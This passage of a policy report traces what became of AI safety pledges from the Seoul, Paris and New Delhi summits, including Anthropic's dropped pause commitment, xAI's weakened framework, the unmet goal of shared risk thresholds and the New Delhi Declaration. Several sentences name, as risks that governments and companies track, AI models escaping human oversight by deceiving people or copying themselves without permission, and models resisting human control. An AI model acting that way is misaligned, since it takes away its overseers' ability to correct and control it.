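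On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, rules for outside review and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. It also recommends safety measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July, but version 3.4 still contained the recommendations and the appendix.

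Anthropic mainly argued that pausing alone could backfire. In a post quoted by Shapero (2026) in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, the company wrote that if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, which could result in "a world that is less safe". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

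The argument depends on what the other companies would do. If they would ignore a pause, Anthropic would lose influence over the technology and gain little safety. If a pause by a leading company would alarm governments or embarrass rivals into pausing too, giving up the option of pausing in advance is a real loss. This is untested, because no leading company has paused under such a policy while its rivals continued.

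Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. They asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post from inside the company, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Earlier versions had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

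That is a fair defence of the change under Anthropic's own policy, but the company had also joined the Seoul Commitments, and paragraph IV makes no exception for what competitors do. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain why, which Anthropic did at length, but the change gave up much of what made paragraph IV worth having.

Other companies made similar changes with less explanation. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions each of the xAI and Google DeepMind frameworks and found that optional language had replaced firm language without a clear justification. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. By August it had dropped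 the commitment to outside testing and wrote only that it "may" notify law enforcement.

xAI's February draft contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published a month later, did not include the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues do not show that xAI removed them for this reason, but outsiders cannot rule it out because xAI gave no public explanation. xAI therefore appears to have fallen short of the Seoul promise to give reasons for changes, which is one of the easiest promises in the text to check.

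Companies' frameworks have become more thorough about finding risks, even as their promises to stop have become weaker. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation of people, models that resist human control, and risks from models it uses only internally. Meta describes its threat scenarios in more detail and has promised to publish how it intends its models to behave. The Future of Life Institute noted that five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached.

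### The governments' promise on shared thresholds

Under the Commitments, each company chooses its own thresholds, so the same model might be acceptable to one company and too dangerous for another. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 22 May 2024, governments set out to find common thresholds. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

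The ministers agreed to an ambition to develop proposals, but did not promise to adopt them. The British government made this sound firmer. Its technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) that countries "will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". The ministers did say what they would produce and by when, so an outsider could tell whether any proposals had appeared.

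The 27 countries that endorsed the statement included the United States, Britain, France, India, Japan, South Korea, the UAE, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The EU also endorsed it, but the African Union did not. Chinese officials attended in person and joined the discussions on safety, but China did not endorse the statement.

The ministers agreed on the two abilities that worried them most. One was a model's ability to give terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The other was its ability to escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers postponed deciding at what level either would become severe.

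That level needed settling because the companies defined it differently. For weapons, the test in Anthropic's 2025 policy was whether a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI compared the help a novice would get with what was available from the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind looked at whether people with low to medium resources could cause additional harm on a severe scale. All three definitions are sensible, but a government could not easily compare the companies' results.

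No shared proposals appeared before the Paris summit. The promises made at Seoul were supposed to be its starting point, but the organisers ignored them entirely, according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* (2025). In May 2025 an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, did some of the missing work when its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) set out what it called the current consensus on thresholds for biological risks. The forum's members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so the companies were describing the limits for their own products.

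California has since begun requiring large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds, and the EU's code asks companies for measurable ones. METR's excerpts show that the developer still defines the thresholds in both cases. Some companies now have a legal reason to set a limit, but governments have not agreed on what it should be.

### Why the companies did more than the governments

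Each company was clearly responsible for its own promise. Amazon could write its framework without asking Google, and would be to blame if it wrote nothing. The ministers needed agreement among 27 countries and the EU, and they did not name a country to write the first draft. By contrast, Bengio was in charge of the scientific report that Britain commissioned at Bletchley, and its interim version came out on time. But clear responsibility cannot fully explain which promises were kept, since Mistral and Zhipu were just as responsible for their own frameworks and published nothing.

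The deadline also helped. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, the January 2025 memo, argues that the summits' regular schedule turned discussion into firm commitments, citing the company frameworks as its example. xAI's draft, published in the same month as the Paris summit, appears to have been rushed to meet the deadline. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before Seoul, so the deadline can explain at most seven of the ten frameworks.

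The governments had the same deadline and missed it, but they faced less scrutiny. METR and The Midas Project listed the companies by name, so journalists could ask a company why it was missing from the lists. Neither group graded the 27 governments. As host, France could have put pressure on them by making thresholds a main item in Paris, but it had other priorities.

Commercial interest best explains which parts of their promise the companies kept. Publishing a framework takes little effort and may reassure customers and regulators, whereas a pause could lose a company its lead. Most of the companies published frameworks, but the leading ones have since backed away from the promise to pause. California passed its law in September 2025, seven months after the deadline, so it cannot account for the first frameworks, though it probably helps to explain the recent updates. The law allows fines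 of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, which gives companies a reason to take their frameworks seriously but also to avoid making them too strict.

Governments had weaker incentives to agree on a threshold, because people would then have expected them to act when a company crossed it. That would have been most uncomfortable for the United States, where most of the leading companies are based.

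Nine months may also have been too short for such a hard technical problem. In Stelling and colleagues' study, risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, had the lowest ceiling of the four groups. Even combining the best practices from all twelve companies would have scored only 39%. They suggest that good methods may not exist yet. That could help explain why governments did not agree on final thresholds, but it is a weaker excuse for not proposing any. The Frontier Model Forum described a consensus on biological risks three months after Paris, and governments could have proposed something similar as a starting point.

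The lack of shared thresholds has become a bigger problem since companies began to make pausing conditional on their competitors pausing too. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that others could verify. According to the Future of Life Institute, they did not define what would trigger such a pause. A threshold agreed by governments would be an obvious trigger, although China would have to accept it too.

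## Paris 2025: a wider agenda, and the refusal of the United States and Britain

France gave the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 an agenda that went well beyond limits for dangerous models. It set up five working groups, on public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Public interest AI means systems and datasets built for social benefit, such as a model that works in a language with too few speakers to interest a large company. The severe risks that had dominated the Bletchley summit now fell under the groups on trust and governance.

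### The case for a wider summit

Most governments have little influence over frontier AI companies, so a summit devoted to catastrophic risk gives a minister from Chile or Senegal little to do. The same minister has to deal with AI's effects on jobs and electricity supply at home. The French organisers consulted 800 companies and civil society groups. Their *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* said that people across the world wanted a say in the design and governance of AI, rather than to be "passive consumers" of it. The organisers also promised a shift "from science fiction to reality" and planned to show 50 projects that served the UN's development goals.

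France was also worried about who would own the technology. Martin Tisné, its special envoy for public interest AI, said that a few companies with closed models might dominate the market, or open models might spread the technology widely. He thought governments could make a valuable contribution because public interest projects were held back mainly by a lack of data rather than computing power. Much of the data that could help researchers treat cancer, for example, is not on the internet, and governments often hold it. Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, quotes Tisné as saying that countries other than the United States and China are "more in the same boat" than they think.

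India, as co-chair, helped lead the work on governance. Abhishek Singh of its IT ministry and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry ran a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups, which met for seven months. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes governance as everything from technical standards to public policies, with safety frameworks as one part. On this view, Bletchley had covered a small part of governance, and most governments had more at stake in the rest.

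France had commercial motives too. In a background note, the Élysée (2025), the president's office, spoke of making Europe more attractive to investors and producing "international artificial intelligence champions". These motives may partly explain why France was not eager to discuss limits on frontier models, though they do not make the argument for a wider agenda wrong.

### What the Statement contains

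The Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, in the Élysée text, has six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides
- ensuring that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration
- using AI in ways that are good for workers and labour markets
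- making AI sustainable for people and the planet
- coordinating international governance

A note at the top limits the text to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". However, the endorsers called for a global reflection on AI that would include humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict.

The African Union Commission endorsed the Statement, which acknowledges the AU's Continental AI Strategy alongside the work of the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe. The mention gives the strategy international recognition but no money, and no endorser promised to help carry it out.

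Three new projects were meant to put the priorities into practice: a platform for public interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories on AI and jobs. The Statement names no host, members or starting date for the jobs network. It also assigns nobody to check progress, and instead lists other meetings, including a summit in Kigali and the World AI Conference, "to follow up on our commitments".

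The governance paragraph was weakened at the last moment. In the Élysée text that EU governments had on 7 February, participants "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", a task on which Singh and Verdier's group had spent seven months. In the final version, participants only take note of discussions in other forums.

### Why Britain refused

The British government said that it agreed with much of the Statement but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. In July 2025 a minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), gave the House of Lords the same two reasons in almost the same words, but did not say what wording Britain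 would have accepted.

Both criticisms are accurate. The Statement does not mention national security, and on governance it mostly refers to work done elsewhere. But the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had prepared, was hardly more practical about governance, and endorsing a vague text commits a government to very little. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with.

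Many people suspected that Britain wanted to please Washington, which was about to put tariffs on steel. Downing Street denied it and said the decision was about "our own national interest". UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* questions whether the wish to please Washington is enough to explain the refusal and looks for causes in British domestic policy. The two explanations could both be true, because Britain was already moving from "safety" towards "security", as the new name of its institute showed days later, and a refusal that suited this policy also avoided a quarrel with President Trump.

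### Why the United States refused

The Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, noted that the American government gave no official reason. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, many people guessed that the language on diversity and inclusivity was part of the problem. The best evidence of the government's reasons is the speech Vice-President JD Vance gave on the summit's second day, though he did not mention the Statement.

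Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. In his speech, transcribed as *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he argued that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and would mainly hurt newcomers. He said large companies can afford lawyers, whereas small ones face endless compliance costs under rules such as the EU's data protection law, and some block European users instead. He added that the companies asking most loudly for safety rules were very often the ones already ahead, so governments should ask whether a rule would benefit the public or the company proposing it.

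He also wanted American AI to be the world's "gold standard" and the United States to be other countries' "partner of choice". His government would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. In a warning plainly aimed at China, he said that cheap technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

The argument that regulation favours incumbents is serious, since fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms. But it is a poor argument against the Statement, which regulates nobody and lists avoiding market concentration among its priorities. France and the United States disagreed more deeply about dependence on American technology. Vance invited other countries to build on it, while France wanted them to have an alternative.

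American reactions were divided. Richards, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift". Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which endorsed the Statement, thought the speech was out of touch with the businesses and users who rely on AI. In Nextgov's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (2025), she argued that when AI helps decide who gets a job or a loan, the stakes are too high to go without basic safeguards. President Macron also favoured cutting red tape, but in his closing address (after Vance had left, according to the German broadcaster DW) he said that people would not trust AI without regulation.

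Near the end of his speech, Vance added that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window". By the summer of 2026, his government was asking for time to assess new models before their public release.

### The objection from safety researchers

Safety researchers had a different complaint from either government. RUSI reports that they came to Paris expecting a change of priorities, but also expecting the organisers to respect the process begun at Bletchley. The text contains nothing about catastrophic harm, biological weapons or loss of human control. It commends the first two summits for advancing cooperation on safety and "notes" the voluntary commitments made there, but does not identify which companies had kept them, although the deadline for publishing safety frameworks fell at this summit. The specific risks it promises to keep addressing are those to "information integrity",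 such as disinformation.

The Statement also leaves out the International AI Safety Report and the network of safety institutes, although governments had funded both to get better evidence for discussing severe risks.

France and India had good reasons to add jobs, energy and access to the agenda, but adding them did not require removing severe risks, so their case does not really answer this objection. Including a request that governments finish their work on thresholds would have taken no money from public interest projects. It might have lost France some endorsements, though the United States probably would not have signed anyway. The British government's complaint about national security suggests that tougher wording might have helped persuade Britain to sign.

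### Current AI: $400 million pledged, $3.2 million in first grants

France, Germany, Finland, Slovenia, Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria founded the Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator. The Statement says the platform will support shared data, open models, audits and training, but gives no budget or deadline. The money came through a new foundation called Current AI, which started with pledges of $400 million and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Kahn lists Google and Salesforce among its main corporate backers, and the MacArthur and Ford foundations among the philanthropic ones.

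By July 2026 pledges totalled just over $400 million, including €100 million from France, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. The foundation had therefore raised little beyond its opening pledges and needed about $2.1 billion more by early 2030. It awarded its first grants in June 2026, sixteen months after the launch. They totalled $3.2 million, less than 1% of the pledges, and went to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The organisations' projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages and tools that let Indigenous communities in the Amazon keep their data within their territory.

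Current AI also builds products with partners. It worked with the Indian government's language unit on Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. In July 2026 it launched Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot that ten organisations, including Mozilla and Hugging Face, built in seven weeks.

Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, rejects the idea that $3.2 million is too little to matter, saying that "scale is not always the measure". She is probably right about datasets in neglected languages, since a modest grant can produce something that no company would pay for. Her argument is less convincing for the foundation's larger aim, a free public alternative to the big companies' AI. The International Energy Agency reported in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that five large technology companies made capital investments of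 more than $400 billion that year, a thousand times what Current AI's funders have pledged in total.

### The energy observatory opens two months late

The International Energy Agency (IEA) made the most precise promise in Paris. Its director, Fatih Birol, announced that the agency would open an observatory on energy, AI and data centres on 10 April 2025, alongside a special report. The IEA's work plan confirms that the report came out in April, but the observatory opened in June.

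The observatory, a public website, shows how much electricity data centres use in each region and, at its launch, had 20 case studies of AI in the energy sector, including one on schools in Stockholm that use AI to cut their heating needs (IEA). The agency planned to add more detailed data in 2026. It has since reported that data centres' electricity demand rose by 17% in 2025, compared with 3% for electricity demand as a whole.

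A delay of two months is minor, and outsiders can easily see that the agency kept its promise. Unlike the organisers of the other projects, it already had statisticians and a relevant programme of work, and did not need governments to agree on anything new. However, the observatory only takes measurements, and the agency admits that information on planned data centres is still patchy. No government in Paris promised to limit their energy use.

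### A coalition that is easy to join

France, the UN Environment Programme and the ITU launched the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries, according to the French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). By spring 2026 the coalition, now called the Coalition for Sustainable AI, had about 220 members and the support of 23 countries and international organisations.

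The coalition's growth is weak evidence of environmental progress, because joining requires little of members. The coalition is not a legal entity and asks members for no money. Much of its work consists of events, a directory of members and an online collection of projects. Its more substantial work is on standards. Companies can measure a model's footprint in different ways, for instance by counting only the electricity for running it or by including the manufacture of the chips. Without a common method, nobody can compare their figures. The coalition is working on this with the ITU and other standards bodies. An ITU (2026) update for the New Delhi summit still describes a common approach as something to be developed.

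The coalition also helped run a competition to make AI models smaller and less energy-intensive, whose winners were due in July 2026, and planned a guide for public buyers for the second half of that year. These projects are useful, but none requires members to use less electricity. The coalition's *Members & Supporters* page lists Britain as a government supporter, so refusing to sign the Statement did not keep Britain out of the practical work. The page does not list the United States.

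### China in, the United States and Britain out

Fifty-seven countries endorsed the Paris Statement, about twice as many as at Bletchley, and seven of them are African: Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. China returned after staying out of the Seoul texts. Its endorsement matters because it is one of the two leading AI powers. But the Statement calls for AI that is "human rights based" and transparent without saying what governments must do, so China could endorse it without changing any policy.

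Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but, like the United States and Britain, are missing from the Paris list. RUSI describes several Bletchley countries as having refused, though some governments may have been slow or absent.

The American and British refusals did little damage to the projects on languages, data and energy statistics. Google, Salesforce and several American foundations put money into Current AI although the US government had rejected the Statement, and the energy observatory relied on an agency that was already operating.

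The British and American institutes were the ones that had tested unreleased frontier models, and few of the 57 endorsing governments could have taken their place. But the Paris text contained nothing about testing, so endorsing it would not have obliged the two institutes to do more. The loss was political, because the United States and China had both endorsed a warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley. China also endorsed the Paris text, which omitted that warning, but the United States did not.

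## New Delhi 2026: a text that nearly everyone could endorse

A year after refusing the Paris Statement, the American and British governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. China, Russia and the EU also endorsed it, and no earlier summit text had the support of all five. India managed this with a short document about access to AI, skills, science and energy use. It contains no deadline, sum of money or arrangement for checking what anyone does, and the words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in it.

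### Ninety countries, the EU and a farming fund

The list that India's Ministry of External Affairs published under the text has 92 numbered entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances farming in poorer countries. News reports gave lower figures, mostly because governments were still joining when the reports were written.

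Delegates expected the text on Friday 20 February. That day Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, told reporters it had more than 70 signatories and he hoped to pass 80. He held it back until Saturday to "maximise the number", according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to ‘maximise’ signatories*. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two organisations had endorsed it by then. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the summit, and one more country must have joined before the ministry completed its list.

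| Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 86 | Countries on Saturday 21 February |
| 88 | The same countries plus two organisations |
| 89 | Countries after the three late endorsements |
| 91 | The same countries plus two organisations |
| 92 | The ministry's list: 90 countries, the EU and IFAD |

A few other figures are mistaken. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) counts 89 countries and the EU but leaves out IFAD. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, gives 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD, which counts the two organisations twice.

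Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the declaration, as did Iran and Israel, and every member of the G7 and the EU. Twelve of the endorsing countries are African, compared with seven in Paris. But the 90 endorsers are still less than half of the UN's 193 members, and they do not include Nigeria, South Africa or Turkey, which had each endorsed at least one earlier summit text.

### What the endorsers agreed to

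India arranged the text around the summit's seven pillars. Under each one, the governments make general remarks and then mention one or more voluntary initiatives.

| Pillar | Initiative | What the endorsers do |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "take note of" it |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | "take note of" it |
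| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note | "recognize the development of" the Commons, "as well as" the note |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "take note of" it |
| Access for social empowerment | An unnamed platform for exchanging knowledge | "take note of the development of" it |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development | "take note of" both |
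| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles and a playbook on infrastructure | "recognize" that the principles "would guide us"; "take note of" the playbook |

In diplomatic language, a government that "takes note of" a document acknowledges that it exists without approving it. That phrase and the word "recognize" each appear six times in the declaration, which is roughly 900 words long. "Voluntary" appears ten times, including three times in the phrase "voluntary and non-binding".

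Only two passages sound like promises. In the preamble, the endorsers "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, "while respecting national sovereignty". At the end, they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations". An outsider could not tell whether a government had done either, so the declaration contains no commitments.

Governments could also endorse some of the initiatives separately, and far fewer did. Kulkarni (2026), in *From Dialogue to Deployment*, an article in the Indian weekly Organiser, reports that the Charter, the guidance note and the principles on resilient and efficient AI each received endorsements from 22 countries, and the principles on reskilling from 24 countries and organisations. Singh and colleagues count 25 endorsers of the Charter, including international organisations. On either count, only about a quarter of those who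 took note of the Charter also endorsed it, although it is voluntary and non-binding. One possible reason is that some governments were not involved in drafting it.

The New Delhi Declaration also omits the words "governance", "regulation" and "human rights", as well as "inclusive" and "sustainable", which the title of the Paris Statement used to describe AI. Fortune listed ethical safeguards and transparency among the declaration's ambitions, but the text mentions neither.

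Some of these words do appear in the titles of the summit's other documents, listed in IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* on the official website. The "Guidance Note on AI Governance" is probably what the declaration calls a "voluntary guidance note", and the "Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI" may well be the declaration's unnamed platform. Singh and colleagues write that the working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" proposed an "AI Safety Commons". The declaration has a "Trusted AI Commons" instead, under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". Three similar omissions suggest that somebody objected to the words, though any one of them could be an accident of drafting.

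### The wording was settled before the summit

The revised draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February is almost identical to the final text. India's officials afterwards corrected some grammar, changed a spelling, added a comma and removed a blank space for the number of countries, but they did not add or remove any ideas. The Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), sent out three days after the revised draft, reproduces it with its mistakes.

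Vaishnaw's explanation for the delay is therefore believable. The extra day went into finding more endorsers, and any arguments still going on over the wording on the Friday did not change the text. This also means that the leaders' and experts' discussions in New Delhi, including those about the dangers of AI, had no effect on it.

The wording on safe and trustworthy AI has changed since 2023. At Bletchley, governments said that AI should be made and used "in a manner that is safe" and be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", as ThePrint's *India, 27 other countries and EU sign first international declaration* reported. The closest statement in the New Delhi Declaration is that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI is foundational to building trust" and to getting the most out of AI for society and the economy.

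The Bletchley sentence sets a vague standard, but a critic could still say that an unsafe product fell short of it. The New Delhi sentence gives a reason why security is useful but sets no expectation that anyone should provide it. "Safe" has also become "secure", which is narrower in ordinary technical use, since a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice may still be secure against hackers.

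The New Delhi text has no equivalent to the Bletchley warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The closest passage is a remark that deepening "our understanding of the potential security aspects" remains important. Singh and colleagues count fifteen references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, fourteen in the Seoul Declaration, six in the Paris Statement and none in the New Delhi text.

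### Why such different governments could agree

The American position had not softened since Paris. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the delegation, said on the Friday of the summit that "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. His government still endorsed the declaration, which was broadly consistent with his statement because the text proposes no global governance. The text also omits the UN's new scientific panel on AI and the UN Global Dialogue that was due to open in Geneva in July. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) calls this omission "particularly striking", because the UN set up both to become its central venues for AI.

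The United States had other reasons to be pleased with the summit. It issued a joint declaration with India promising an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", and India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. After that, the United States had little to gain from embarrassing its host over a non-binding text.

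Britain's change of mind is harder to explain. The New Delhi Declaration addresses neither of the objections Britain raised in Paris, since it doesn't mention governance and its few words on security don't refer to national security. By those standards, Britain should have refused again. Ministers may have felt that a text with such modest aims didn't need to meet them. The United States also endorsed the declaration, so Britain has now made the same choice as Washington at all four summits. This fits the suspicion that Britain had been following the United States, but doesn't prove it.

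China had already accepted the Paris Statement, which called for AI based on human rights, so it had no obvious reason to object to a weaker text. Russia was the newcomer, and Singh and colleagues note its absence from both the Bletchley and Seoul texts. The New Delhi declaration refers to "national sovereignty" and "national laws" but not to rights, which probably made it easier for Moscow to accept.

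The EU needed a text that did not contradict its own AI Act. The sentence on security shows how one text could suit both Brussels and Washington. The endorsers recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation" while serving the public interest. The sentence does not rank these, so an American official can point to the voluntary measures and a European one can describe the AI Act as an appropriate framework, without either having to give way.

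### Which of the new platforms exist

The declaration would matter more if the initiatives it mentions had become useful, but there is little evidence that the four most notable ones were in use by late 2026.

The **Global AI Impact Commons** has the best claim. It is an online repository of AI projects that have already helped particular groups of people, such as farmers, patients or students. Each entry uses the same format to list the project's results, its partners, and the money, staff and technology another country would need to copy it. One entry describes Adalat AI, whose system is used in Indian courtrooms. According to the entry, the system could work in African countries because their courts share a common-law history with India's and it needs only modest resources.

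Singh and colleagues described the repository as a working product in April 2026. They are not neutral, since Carnegie India helped build it, but they acknowledge that it needs a permanent home and steady funding so that someone can check new entries and update old ones. They also suggest including failures, since officials can learn from a system that harmed its users or that its owners shut down. Adalat AI is now running pilots in Africa, but that does not show that anyone there found it through the Commons. It is unclear how many governments have used the repository.

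The **Trusted AI Commons** is meant to collect tools and benchmarks for testing AI systems, so that regulators and small companies don't have to build their own. India published a framework for it. The OECD, Mozilla, Britain's AI Security Institute and others then invited developers to submit free, open-source tools by 31 March 2026. The OECD describes the Commons on its page as "upcoming", and there is no clear sign that it has opened since. Selected tools were to go into an existing OECD catalogue, so they may still be useful if the Commons never opens.

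The **network of AI for science institutions** is at a similar stage. India, Canada and Singapore led the working group behind it. *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, describes a "virtual network" that will use a digital platform to connect researchers, share methods and pool resources. The ministry's factsheet names no member institutions and gives no budget or starting date.

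The **Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI** is a document meant to widen access to what Singh and colleagues call foundational AI resources, such as computing power, datasets and open models. These are expensive, but neither the Charter's supporters nor the other endorsers attached any money to the declaration. In his opening remarks at the summit, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global AI fund of $3 billion, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory From Consensus to Capability* (2026), but the declaration does not mention it. The fund would probably have mattered more than the Charter to a country without data centres.

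The New Delhi Declaration gives no opening date or responsible agency for any of its platforms, whereas the energy observatory promised in Paris had both.

### Two promises from the companies

The most specific promises in New Delhi came from companies, as they had in Seoul. Thirteen companies agreed to the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, and the Asia Group names eleven of them. Seven had also joined the Seoul Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other four are the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

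The companies' first promise was to publish anonymous, combined statistics about how people use their AI systems by the next summit, in June 2027. These should help governments see how AI is affecting jobs, skills and productivity. Outsiders will be able to check whether each company has published statistics by the deadline. But the companies did not agree on which statistics to publish, so one of them could keep its promise by releasing a few favourable figures that nobody can compare with another company's.

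The second promise was to improve how they test their models in different languages and cultures, especially those that existing tests neglect. It set no deadline, minimum number of languages or required score. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) still call it the first commitment of its kind and "a massive step forward" after years of work by researchers and campaigners.

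Bhatia and colleagues cite a Microsoft Research survey showing that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Translating an English test does not solve the problem. Tuberculosis is common in India, for example, so Indian users will ask about its symptoms and treatment more often than whoever wrote an American health test is likely to have expected.

Building better tests takes people who know the language and the subject. Bhatia and colleagues describe health tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, built with Indian community health workers. The workers explained which terms patients use and how long patients like answers to be. At the summit, Anthropic announced similar work on evaluations with three Indian organisations, including Adalat AI. This is a start, though one company's announcement is little evidence of what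 the other twelve companies are doing.

It is also unclear who will check the companies' progress. The Asia Group expects companies to report their own progress through existing schemes such as the voluntary Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, which grew out of the G7's work on AI. Bhatia and colleagues want independent researchers to be able to run tests without the threat of legal action, and companies to publish their own test results regularly, but the companies did not promise either.

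The companies gave up very little compared with Seoul, where they had agreed to hold back a model whose risks they could not control. In New Delhi they promised to publish usage statistics and to make their products work better in languages that hundreds of millions of potential customers speak. India was already Anthropic's second-largest market. The companies will probably keep these promises better than the Seoul ones, because doing so is in their interest.

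The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Fortune it was "a good sign" that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements between governments. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it had reached the official outcome.

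### Wider participation, or less to disagree about

The summit was the first in the Global South and drew delegations from more than 100 countries, with 22 heads of state or government. Its supporters see it as a correction. Singh and colleagues argue that India established AI's spread to ordinary users and its effects on development as legitimate subjects for international cooperation, rather than matters to deal with after safety. A health minister with too few doctors might reasonably care more about a diagnostic tool that works in the local language than about a threshold for frontier models.

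Critics think India reached agreement by removing whatever governments could disagree about. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported complaints that the text was too generic to protect the public. DFRLab says the text lacks, among other things, enforceable safety standards, a shared research agenda and any way to deal with known harms such as biased systems or the misuse of surveillance. DFRLab acknowledges that the earlier summits did not produce binding standards either.

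The summit's admirers and critics disagree less about the facts than it seems. Kulkarni, who admires the summit, writes that moving the focus from potential harms to potential benefits made room for agreement between governments with different positions on regulation. Critics give the same account, but the two sides differ on whether the agreement was worth having without the focus on harms.

The supporters have a good case on participation, with some limits. More governments came, more endorsed the text, and many contributed to the working groups. DFRLab thinks that countries from Africa, Asia and Latin America shaped the tone of the discussion, "if not yet the substance", and that civil society and workers' organisations had too small a role.

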